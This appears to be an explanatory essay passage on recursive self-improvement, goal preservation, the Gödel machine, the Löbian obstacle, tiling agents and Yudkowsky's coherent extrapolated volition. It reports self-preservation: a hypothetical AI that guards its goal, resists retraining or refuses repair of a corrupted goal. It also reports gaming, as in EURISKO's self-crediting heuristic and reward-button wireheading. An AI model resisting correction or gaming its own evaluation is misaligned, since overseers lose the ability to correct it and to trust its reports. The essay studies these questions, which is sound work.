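The argument is right about direct self-modification, since none of the systems in the table improves itself by reading its weights, working out what they do and writing better ones. But its conclusion that networks could contribute little to their own improvement was wrong. A model can write code for training its successor, select the data or design the tests without understanding its own weights. Some researchers think that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data, which would make these indirect contributions even more important.

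Yampolskiy called this kind of arrangement "indirect" recursive improvement, as opposed to direct improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications itself. METR found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's abilities to later models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for growth faster than exponential. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by the loosest of these definitions, but not by Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, which requires an understanding that current systems lack.

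A takeoff could also look different if a network improves indirectly, by helping to train a successor. Each round takes a large amount of computing power and a training run, and for now people have to agree to both. Unless the network first finds a better method, it can't rewrite itself overnight on the machine it is running on. Each round also produces a new network that acquires its goals from its own training, whereas an AI that edited its own code could, at least in principle, carry its goal over unchanged.

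## How would its goals survive its rewriting of itself?

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would give a seed AI one instruction and then let it rewrite almost everything else about itself. If a rewrite lost the instruction, all the intelligence the AI gained afterwards would serve some other goal. The proposal therefore depends on goal preservation, which means that a system still pursues the same goal after modifying itself. The informal argument for expecting this is that an AI must decide whether to adopt a new goal before it has that goal, so it judges the change by its current one.

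### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose that an AI's only goal is to satisfy people's considered wishes, and that its utility function awards points for doing so. It is considering a rewrite that would give it a different goal, making as many computer chips as possible. It predicts these results:

| Option | Wishes satisfied (points) | Chips made (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 80 | 5 |
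| Adopt the new goal | 10 | 1,000 |

The present goal gives the chips no weight, so the AI compares 80 with 10 and rejects the rewrite. It would prefer the second row under the new goal, but it doesn't have that goal when it decides.

An AI doesn't need to be attached to itself to preserve its goals. Yudkowsky noted in *Creating Friendly AI* that a newcomer from the star Aldebaran with the same goal system would usually serve those goals just as well. Some goals, such as completing a single task that nothing can later undo, give an AI no reason to preserve them once they are achieved.

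The argument assumes that the AI has an explicit goal that it can use to evaluate its options and that really governs its choices. An AI driven by a bundle of habits would have no single standard for rejecting a change. The argument also assumes that the AI correctly predicts what a rewrite will do. Suppose the AI finds a faster planning routine and expects it to raise the score from 80 to 90. If the routine contains a bug that changes how the AI reads its goal, the true result might be 10. The AI would still install the routine because it expects a higher score under its present goal, and it would lose that goal as a result.

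Even an AI that valued its goal as described in the argument, and knew that the rewrite might corrupt it, might take the risk. If the faster routine had a 5 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, its expected score would be 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86, still better than 80. On these numbers, the rewrite is worth making if the risk is below 12.5 per cent.

### Small errors over many rewrites

A seed AI would rewrite itself many times, so even a small risk of changing its goal with each rewrite would add up. If each rewrite has a 99 per cent chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that it survives 100 rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. After 1,000 rewrites it is about 1 in 23,000. For the goal to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites, the risk of changing it in each rewrite must be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

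These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the only danger were a single flaw that the AI had a 1 per cent chance of starting with, its goal would survive 100 rewrites 99 per cent of the time. If somebody caught and reversed nine errors in ten, the chance of survival would rise from 37 per cent to about 90. But an AI with a corrupted goal would judge the repair by that goal and might well resist it, so the repair would probably have to come from its programmers or from an earlier copy.

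Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) lists three requirements for Friendly AI. The first is to maintain a "well-specified abstract invariant" in a goal system that modifies itself, meaning something that stays the same while other things change. The invariant has to be abstract because the AI may replace any particular line of code, and well specified because nobody can check that a vague aim has survived. The other requirements are to choose something good for the AI to do, and to design an invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

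He thought the last of these was the hard part and called maintaining an invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". His list of easier projects, all of which end in human extinction, shows why he wanted both. One is to build an AI that improves itself by probabilistic changes and keeps no fixed target. Another is to make self-improvement almost perfectly reliable without understanding the target well enough to choose a good one, in which case preserving the goal would make the mistake permanent.

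### What the AI would have to want

*Creating Friendly AI* had already discussed the problem at length in a section called "Seed AI Goal Systems". Yudkowsky assumed that a mature seed AI could change any byte of its own memory. If it believed that something ought to have a desirability of 28, it could set the value to 28 directly. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," because its programmers could not hold it to a goal it wanted to drop.

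Yudkowsky concluded that a safeguard lasts only if the AI has a reason to keep it. The safeguard has to appear in the AI's description of itself, or a later change may overwrite it by accident. The AI's current goals have to justify it, or the AI will remove it as dead code. For example, code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras show, will work only until the AI can examine the reasons for its beliefs. He expected imposed prohibitions, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, to fail in the same way. Programmers who relied on them would need more prohibitions to protect the first ones, and would have to fear every gain in the AI's intelligence.

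He wanted Friendliness to be more like a fast sorting algorithm. If somebody swaps the algorithm for a slower one, the AI will switch it back as soon as it notices, and if somebody deletes it, the AI will reinvent it. Programmers can add features that a young AI couldn't have invented, as long as it would eventually have invented them itself. On this view, the 37 per cent figure is too pessimistic for most of the goal system, because the AI would repair the damage itself. The figure still applies to the central part, which the AI needs in order to recognise damage.

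An AI that wanted to stay Friendly might help guard against its own future failures. Yudkowsky argued that a young AI would recommend precautions if it were shown the code of another new and untested AI, so it should recommend the same ones for itself. His main example is a rule against hiding its thoughts from the programmers. If a future version concluded that hiding them was justified, it would more likely be broken than right. The present AI therefore has reason to help build a record of its thoughts that no later version can alter. This works only while the AI's goals are sound, and Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that had already gone wrong probably wouldn't care about the rule.

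Lenat's EURISKO showed what can happen when a program is too weak to foresee the effects of its changes to itself. One of its heuristics earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the program could not change it. Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, and by luck that heuristic was among the first EURISKO deleted.

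Yudkowsky thought Lenat's solution would probably work for any AI in its early stages but not for a mature one. He suggested that a young AI avoid all changes that refer to its goal system, and relax this rule only as it became able to predict the results of such changes. He also answered the objection that it is circular to use a goal to justify protecting that same goal. A person can refuse a lobotomy because they value their intelligence, even though they use their frontal lobes to make that decision. Similarly, an AI can protect the stored representation of a goal as a means of achieving the goal.

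Directed evolution offers no such protection. If engineers copy an AI, mutate the copies at random and keep the best chess players, the copies will tend to lose every feature that doesn't help them win at chess, including any concern for people. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI taking part in such a process could screen the mutations twice, first with a light check and then with a much stronger one. He thought the programmers should abandon the method if the second check ever caught something the first had missed. He also thought they could keep copies of the original AI to watch for problems, though he still considered evolution less safe than deliberate self-modification.

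He didn't want the AI to preserve its goals exactly as written, because the programmers might have written them wrongly. *Creating Friendly AI* lists "preserving the current supergoal content" among the aims to avoid ("supergoals" are the goals an AI pursues for their own sake). Under what he called external reference semantics, the AI would treat its written goals as evidence about the right ones. So the AI in the table should refuse to switch to making chips but accept a correction to its understanding of human wishes. It would need a standard for telling these changes apart, and it would have to preserve that standard, rather than the written goals, when it rewrote itself.

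All this describes what a well-designed AI would want, but not how a programmer could establish that a particular AI wants it or that a particular rewrite is safe. Researchers turned to mathematical proof for this.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out how a program could require such a proof before every rewrite. He named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician whose work on self-referential formulas inspired it.

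The machine starts with a program for dealing with its environment, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. In the usual version, utility at time t is the expected total of all rewards still to come:

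u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward the machine receives at time t, T is the end of its life, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment.

The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

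Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching further, so the machine doesn't automatically take the first improvement it finds. Suppose the present code would earn 90 if it never changed, and a candidate would earn 100. If the machine can expect 110 by continuing to search, the theorem is false for this candidate, so the machine doesn't adopt it. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms, its resources and its initial method of search.

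The AI judges each rewrite by its original utility function, so it would accept a version with a different goal only if that version scored better by the old one. A valid proof from true axioms also has no 1 per cent failure rate, so the risk doesn't compound with each rewrite. The remaining risk is in the axioms, which may leave out a hardware fault, describe the environment wrongly, or contain a utility function that isn't what the designers meant. Schmidhuber's sum of rewards could easily be such a utility function. In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that an AI built around a reward button might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of reward.

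Requiring proof is also very restrictive. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that in some contrived environments it would never prove that any rewrite was useful. He wasn't worried, because he thought people can't do much either where no proof exists. But engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements because they do well in tests, and so does the Darwin Gödel Machine.

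### Why a proof-based AI cannot simply trust its successor

A harder problem appears when the new version will make its own decisions. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of other agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. They called this "tiling" because the design repeats like tiles. The simplest way to define such an agent runs into what they called the Löbian obstacle.

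The agent can't check its successor's decisions one at a time, because if it could predict all of them, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. In a paper summarized in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They used the name "Vingean reflection" for reliable reasoning about more intelligent future versions of oneself. Such reasoning has to be abstract, much as a spectator can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves.

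The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. Löb's theorem holds for any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. T can't prove this for every P, because it would then prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and therefore that 0 = 1.

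The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which is "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and from the two it proves P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Combining these, T proves "if T proves L, then P", which is L. Since T proves L, it also proves P.

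The obstacle for a self-modifying agent follows in four steps:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
2. It can't predict what the successor will do. It knows only that, whatever the action is, T will have proved it safe.
3. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
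4. By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions that T can already prove safe. The agent would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time, and for a more intelligent successor it can't.

So the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even if that successor would be safe. It can approve one that uses a weaker system. Call some basic system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An agent using T₁ can trust a successor that uses T₀, an agent using T₂ can trust one that uses T₁, and so on. If the first agent uses T₁₀₀, then after 100 rewrites the latest version uses T₀. The series has no weaker system for a successor to use, so this kind of self-improvement has to stop, though the goal may have stayed safe throughout.

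The obstacle is easily confused with the more familiar point that some safe changes have no proof. In the discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic suggested that an AI could require a proof of safety for every modification, and accepted that it would miss some safe ones. The reply was that MIRI's work had started from this strategy, and that an AI could manage without some improvements. The strategy was inadequate, according to the reply, because it also ruled out successors able to think for themselves, which the AI would need.

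A Gödel machine can run into the same difficulty. If the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove, the old version needs some reason to trust proofs in its own system. Yudkowsky's 2004 remark that maintaining an invariant was "relatively straightforward" therefore looks too optimistic. The obstacle arises in an idealised setting where the agent knows its goal exactly and makes no mistakes.

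### Partial solutions

The tiling paper included ways around the obstacle. One of them, Marcello's Waterfall, lets the agent trust its future self, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum summary of the research, explains that this leads to a "procrastination paradox". Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that its future self will press the button, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every day after that, so it never presses the button, even though its goal has not changed.

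A different method, parametric polymorphism, avoids the paradox by leaving the amount of remaining trust as an unspecified number, whereas the series that began with T₁₀₀ starts from a fixed one. A modified version called the Consistency Waterfall avoids it too. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reported that some proof-based agents can tile when they can prove certain basic facts about their environment. Soares showed that one such environment is a causal graph (a diagram of which things affect which) with a particular structure. So the obstacle doesn't make tiling impossible. But a seed AI in the real world could not prove much about its surroundings, and the researchers didn't expect it to. According to MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but studied such proofs because they were the best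 available model of abstract reasoning.

An agent that reasons with probabilities is more realistic and may escape the obstacle altogether. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced work on this approach by Paul Christiano, who worked with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on tiling. His system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, instead of only proving them or failing to. Its statements about its own probabilities can't be exact, but they can be accurate to within any margin of error, however small. This inexactness is enough to avoid the contradiction that comes from complete self-trust. Christiano and his colleagues showed that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but not how a computer could calculate one.

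*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, which a computer could in principle run, that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. It can estimate how likely it is that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), what a very long computation will output, or what its own probabilities are. The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept being wrong in the same way, some strategy could exploit the error, so the error has to disappear in the long run.

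This gives a machine a sensible way to hold beliefs about mathematics and about itself without first proving them. It doesn't specify how the machine should act on those beliefs or protect its goal. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that may take, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. A seed AI could lose its goal in one of its first 100 rewrites, well before its beliefs about itself became reliable.

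### Tiling without proofs

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to the problem in *Understanding Trust* (2025), this time for agents that maximise expected utility. They define a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he hadn't shown that any agent maximising expected utility would tile.

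An agent that likes its goal may still have reason to rewrite itself if its way of making decisions serves that goal badly. In one example, a being that can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. If it had known about the game in advance, it would have done better to change its decision rule so that it would pay.

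*Understanding Trust* therefore uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. This agent already pays the $10, so it has nothing to gain from the rewrite. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible situation. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only behaviour affects the outcome, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

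Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this result. An agent that has planned everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision, so the result doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle. In another version of the theory, the agent makes each choice as it arises, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button on two occasions and can't remember its first choice on the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it assigns probability q to its other choice being green, then green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). When q is below one third it presses red, though green both times would pay twice as much. To prove that this version tiles, they had to assume that such failures don't happen, which they called a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption. They went on to look for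 weaker assumptions.

The theorems also assume that every self-modification is certain to work. They can therefore show that an agent has no reason to change itself, but not that it won't do so by accident. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer a change may still be indifferent to it. Demski and colleagues presented their results as sketches and wrote that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice.

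### Goals that come from training

The theorems are even further from the systems that AI companies build. Demski and colleagues expect that powerful AIs may be able to modify their own "source code or neural weights", but the agents they model have a known utility function, a definite set of probabilities and a fixed list of possible modifications. A trained network may not have a utility function, and if it does, nobody can currently read it off the weights. So nobody can check whether the assumptions of a tiling theorem hold for that network.

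The informal argument applies more easily because it requires only a system that has something like a goal, understands that a change would alter that goal, and can affect whether the change happens. A network that met these conditions would have a reason to resist retraining, and the reason would be just as strong if the goal was a mistake. Demski and colleagues count this resistance as part of the same subject. They define trust as having no wish to modify someone, so an AI that trusts people in this sense would not interfere with their decision to correct it or shut it down.

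In ordinary training, however, the network doesn't have to compare a new goal with its old one and approve the change, which is the decision the argument relies on. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve a score. In this respect training resembles the directed evolution that Yudkowsky warned against in 2001. Training reliably preserves only what the score measures, so a goal that doesn't affect the score can drift.

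A network that helped to train its successor would have more influence, because it could choose data and design tests to pass on its goal. But it could not prove anything useful about what billions of new weights would do, so it would have to judge from experiments whether it had succeeded. Each successor would carry some risk of a changed goal. There would be fewer generations than in a program that rewrites itself every hour. With a new successor every six months, ten generations would take five years. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the goal would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten. At 90 per cent per generation, that chance would fall to 35 per cent. There is no established way to measure the actual reliability. The long gaps between generations would at least give people time to examine each successor before it helped to train the next,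 and to repair a changed goal if their tests revealed it.

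## What would the seed AI be asked to work out about human wishes?

A seed AI that kept its goal through every rewrite could still do enormous harm if the goal was bad. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed giving it a question to answer about people instead of a list of values to promote. A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under specified improvements, such as knowing more or thinking longer. The AI would have to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which is the part of these volitions on which people would strongly agree.

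### Why not write the values in?

People who thought about AI morality in 2004 often had a short list of principles to offer. Yudkowsky called such lists the "Four Great Moral Principles" or the Ten Commandments, and thought they left out nearly everything. To show why, he imagined human values as a sum, though he didn't believe that people really have utility functions:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

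Here x is an outcome, and each term is its score on one thing people care about. (The number 245 stands for "hundreds".) A programmer who writes ten principles gives the AI, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms. The AI gives the other 235 no weight, so it will sacrifice any amount of them for the smallest gain in the ten.

Suppose the programmer includes safety but forgets liberty. One possible future scores 90 for safety and 80 for liberty, and another scores 91 and 0. People would prefer the first, by a total of 170 to 91, but the AI compares only the safety scores and chooses the second. Yudkowsky's own example was the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but care nothing for their freedom.

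He thought real attempts would go worse than this. Moral principles are written for people who already have human emotions, and those emotions supply most of the meaning. An AI taught that suffering is bad might conclude that everyone should be killed painlessly, which a child taught the same thing wouldn't.

A longer list would not solve the problem. Arbital's online reference entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* mentions the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness and some 25 other items, and is certainly incomplete. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) surveys research in psychology and neuroeconomics and also concludes that human values are complex and hard to specify.

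Even a complete list of human values would preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. Arbital suggests that the ancient Greeks would have programmed a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky pointed out that slavery once seemed normal, and that something we do without a thought, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school, might appall our descendants as much as slavery appalls us. He complained that nobody who proposed a set of principles had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He also thought that whoever happened to program the first superintelligence had no right to choose its values for everybody else.

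The philosopher Nick Bostrom later coined the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure for finding the right goals instead of the goals themselves. People who disagree about the goals may find it easier to agree on a procedure. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would want the average, but both could accept an AI that weighs the experimental evidence. Agreeing to this would be easiest before they knew the result.

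### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky explained volition with the example of a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, and if he gets box A he will wish he had chosen B.

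Somebody who knows what Fred would want still has to decide how to help and how much to interfere. They could hand over box B, tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look inside, or quietly move the diamond to box A. They could also let him make the mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time.

The diamond is an easy case because learning one more fact would barely change Fred. In Yudkowsky's hard case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, would give up many of his beliefs, and might become someone he wouldn't now recognise. He would probably write a different AI depending on chance events during those years. Yet his present wishes already bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the solar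 system with paperclips.

Yudkowsky called any procedure that takes facts about Fred and produces his volition a "dynamic". The initial dynamic is the first of these, which the programmers write and which can later be replaced. He warned that calling a program a volition-extrapolating dynamic doesn't guarantee anything about what it does, since someone could give the same name to a program that imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and interpreted the waving of its leaves.

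The procedure should approximate a hypothetical experiment in which somebody adds knowledge to your mind, has you think for a year, or lets you grow up for another fifty years, and then looks at what you want. Yudkowsky aimed to turn "what do people really want?" into a question of fact, so that answering it would take only intelligence. A superintelligence would then be well suited to answering it even if it had no moral insight of its own.

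He didn't want people to treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running others' lives for their own good. An AI would need different precautions.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defined CEV, in what he called poetic terms, as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

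"Knew more" corrects mistakes about facts, as in the case of the diamond. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, called the idea behind this the epistemic intuition that the motives we would have with full information are improvements on those we have without it. The clause can't resolve every conflict between Fred's beliefs and the facts. If he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty, no single choice follows from his wishes.

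The clause "thought faster" corrects poor reasoning. You might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but another week of thought would show you how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended the clause to cover thinking more intelligently, even with additional neurons, so it allows much larger changes to a person than its wording suggests.

"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts others and must be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has invented this explanation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually stop believing in celestial beings, but his wish to be free of hatred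 will grow stronger. When the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, he is horrified that he ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

This clause improves Fred by his own standards, and by ours only because he shares them. If Fred had admired vengeance and been ashamed of his pity, the clause could have made him more determined to kill, unless the other clauses changed his mind. Yudkowsky saw no way to avoid starting from the actual person: "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." The AI can start by asking what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then make him wiser in that sense, ask him again, and keep going.

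"Had grown up farther together" adds other people to the extrapolation. Someone who spent fifty years reflecting in isolation would probably turn out badly, and would not be much like the person they would have become around others. The AI should therefore extrapolate how people would argue with and influence each other, including the social pressures that make them kinder. It might leave out influences that people would judge not worth having, such as the most appealing trashy television. This clause makes the task far more complicated, because what Fred would come to want depends on what everyone around him would come to want.

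The rest of the definition covers how the AI should use the results. The AI should act where extrapolated wishes converge and support each other. It should ask whether Fred wants a given desire to count before asking what his desires imply. It should also be able to rewrite the whole procedure if people would wish it, which Yudkowsky called renormalisation.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolations would be much more reliable than others. Yudkowsky suggested three measures of reliability, but he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

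Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. If the best possible prediction is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out. The cause may be true randomness, missing information or a calculation too large to carry out.

Muddle is how much a wish contradicts itself. Suppose you would not want a banana if you got one, but would complain if you didn't. Both reactions are perfectly predictable, so the wish has no spread, but nobody can satisfy you.

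Distance is how remote a wish is from your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish once somebody explained it. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious only after a long education. Fred's change of heart about Steve is an example. You would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible, however patiently somebody explained it.

Extrapolating further always adds distance, but it can raise or lower the spread. Spread can rise when a person hasn't decided what sort of person to become, because hundreds of their later decisions are then unpredictable too. It can fall when extrapolation settles a choice. In Yudkowsky's example, someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. If spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than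 guess.

### How much agreement is enough?

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, as long as those volitions are clear and predictable on the point and no strong disagreement opposes them. Coherence rises when more people agree, and when they feel the wish more strongly or base it on a more settled philosophy. It falls when more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less.

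This differs from a majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but a simple one with invented numbers shows how it could happen. Multiply each group's share of the population by the strength of its wish and by its clarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Share | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
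|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the change | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Against the change | 10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9 |

The remaining 30 per cent don't care. The minority wins by 9 to 6, so the AI leaves things as they are. If the majority felt twice as strongly, its weight would be 12. That still might not be enough, because Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block agreement than to create it. If support had to be at least double the opposition, the majority would need a weight of 18.

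The result depends on comparing how strongly different people feel, but the essay gives no common scale for doing this. Giving weight to intensity is also not always desirable. Arbital at first recommended Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain and can use most of their influence on the matters they care about most. Vegans could then protect animals without being a majority, since few other people would care much about hurting animals. But Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the proposal, found a serious flaw in the version where a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the delegates fail to agree.

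Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. To an ordinary person, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is worse than a future worth nothing, so the other 99 per cent would give up everything to avoid it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and said that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

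Yudkowsky also thought that an AI should need less agreement to heed a warning than to carry out a positive command. If people have 1,000 possible futures, ruling out one leaves them 999 to choose from, but steering them into one rules out the other 999. He gave the example of remote future selves who have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody today can understand. That chance is a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes that exist. So as distance and spread increase, positive commands should lose force much faster than warnings.

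He changed his mind about the status of these rules within two days of writing them. He had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a description of a pleasant world. If changing the rules requires compromise, even people who want to abandon compromise have to compromise to do so, which makes the programmers' first attempt very hard to improve. He decided that a strong enough agreement might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic outright. He kept the rules in the essay as "auxiliary dynamics", which the initial dynamic could include only if they didn't get in the way of better ones. This made the proposal easier to correct, but left it without a settled rule for how much agreement is enough.

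### Whose wishes count?

Any measure of agreement needs a list of the people who have to agree. Yudkowsky wanted to start with everyone alive, giving the programmers no more weight than anybody else.

Yudkowsky defended this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence. They are clever enough to succeed and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They try to think of advice that would stop an atheist American Jew in the same position from ruining the future. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, but they can advise him not to trust his present opinions, to ask what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world. He would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky adopted the rule because opponents could recommend it to each other, but the argument works only for people who already suspect they may be wrong. He admitted that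 he didn't know whether two such cautious projects would still find something to fight over.

An obvious alternative is to extrapolate each person separately and give all of them control over their own lives. Yudkowsky was drawn to this as a final arrangement but rejected it as a first step, because a collective procedure can decide to give individuals complete independence, while separate individuals would have no way to revise the rules about how they interact. He also worried about infants. The expectation that a baby will become an adult human comes from its genes and its parents, and its mind at six months might not contain that wish, so a baby extrapolated alone might develop into something very strange.

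Arbital explains why the list should include babies and uncontacted tribes but not animals, aliens or the dead. The living can add others later, but if the programmers include animals by mistake, it may be impossible to reverse. People might bitterly regret obeying animals' extrapolated wishes. Neither animals nor the dead will withdraw their support from the project if they are left out. Babies won't either, but they will have to live in the future that the AI creates, and their relatives would object if it ignored them.

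These reasons are reasonable, but they don't rule out other choices. A commenter on the Arbital page listed alternatives that other people would probably propose, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, counting future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. The commenter also noted that equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, so they seem poorly suited to avoiding conflict with those groups.

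Counting everyone also means counting people with bad wishes. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that only 20 per cent of humanity is nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The other 80 per cent would not vote for their own misery, but they might let anyone with a computer use it however they liked, including to create and torture innocent conscious beings. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent from later decisions.

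The simple formula for coherence would give the minority some protection. If the selfish majority barely cared about the torture rule, with a strength of 0.2, its weight would be 80 × 0.2 = 16. A minority with a strength of 0.9 would have a weight of 20 × 0.9 = 18 and could block the rule. But if the majority's strength rose to 0.5, its weight would be 40, more than double the minority's. After Yudkowsky made the rules on coherence optional, the minority could not count on this protection.

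Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to write in a bill of rights to prevent a bad outcome. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that there would be no point in asking humanity if the programmers decided the outcome in advance. The most he would allow was a Last Judge, a person who looks once at the extrapolated outcome and can only approve it or stop the project.

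Arbital adds a check by the people who contributed to building the AI. The AI would extrapolate their volitions too, and let them accept or reject humanity's CEV, but not amend it. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to. The contributors would then vote on the new result, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. This would protect against a selfish majority only if the contributors were better than the majority, and it would give them a power that Yudkowsky had said programmers didn't deserve.

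### Is there one answer to find?

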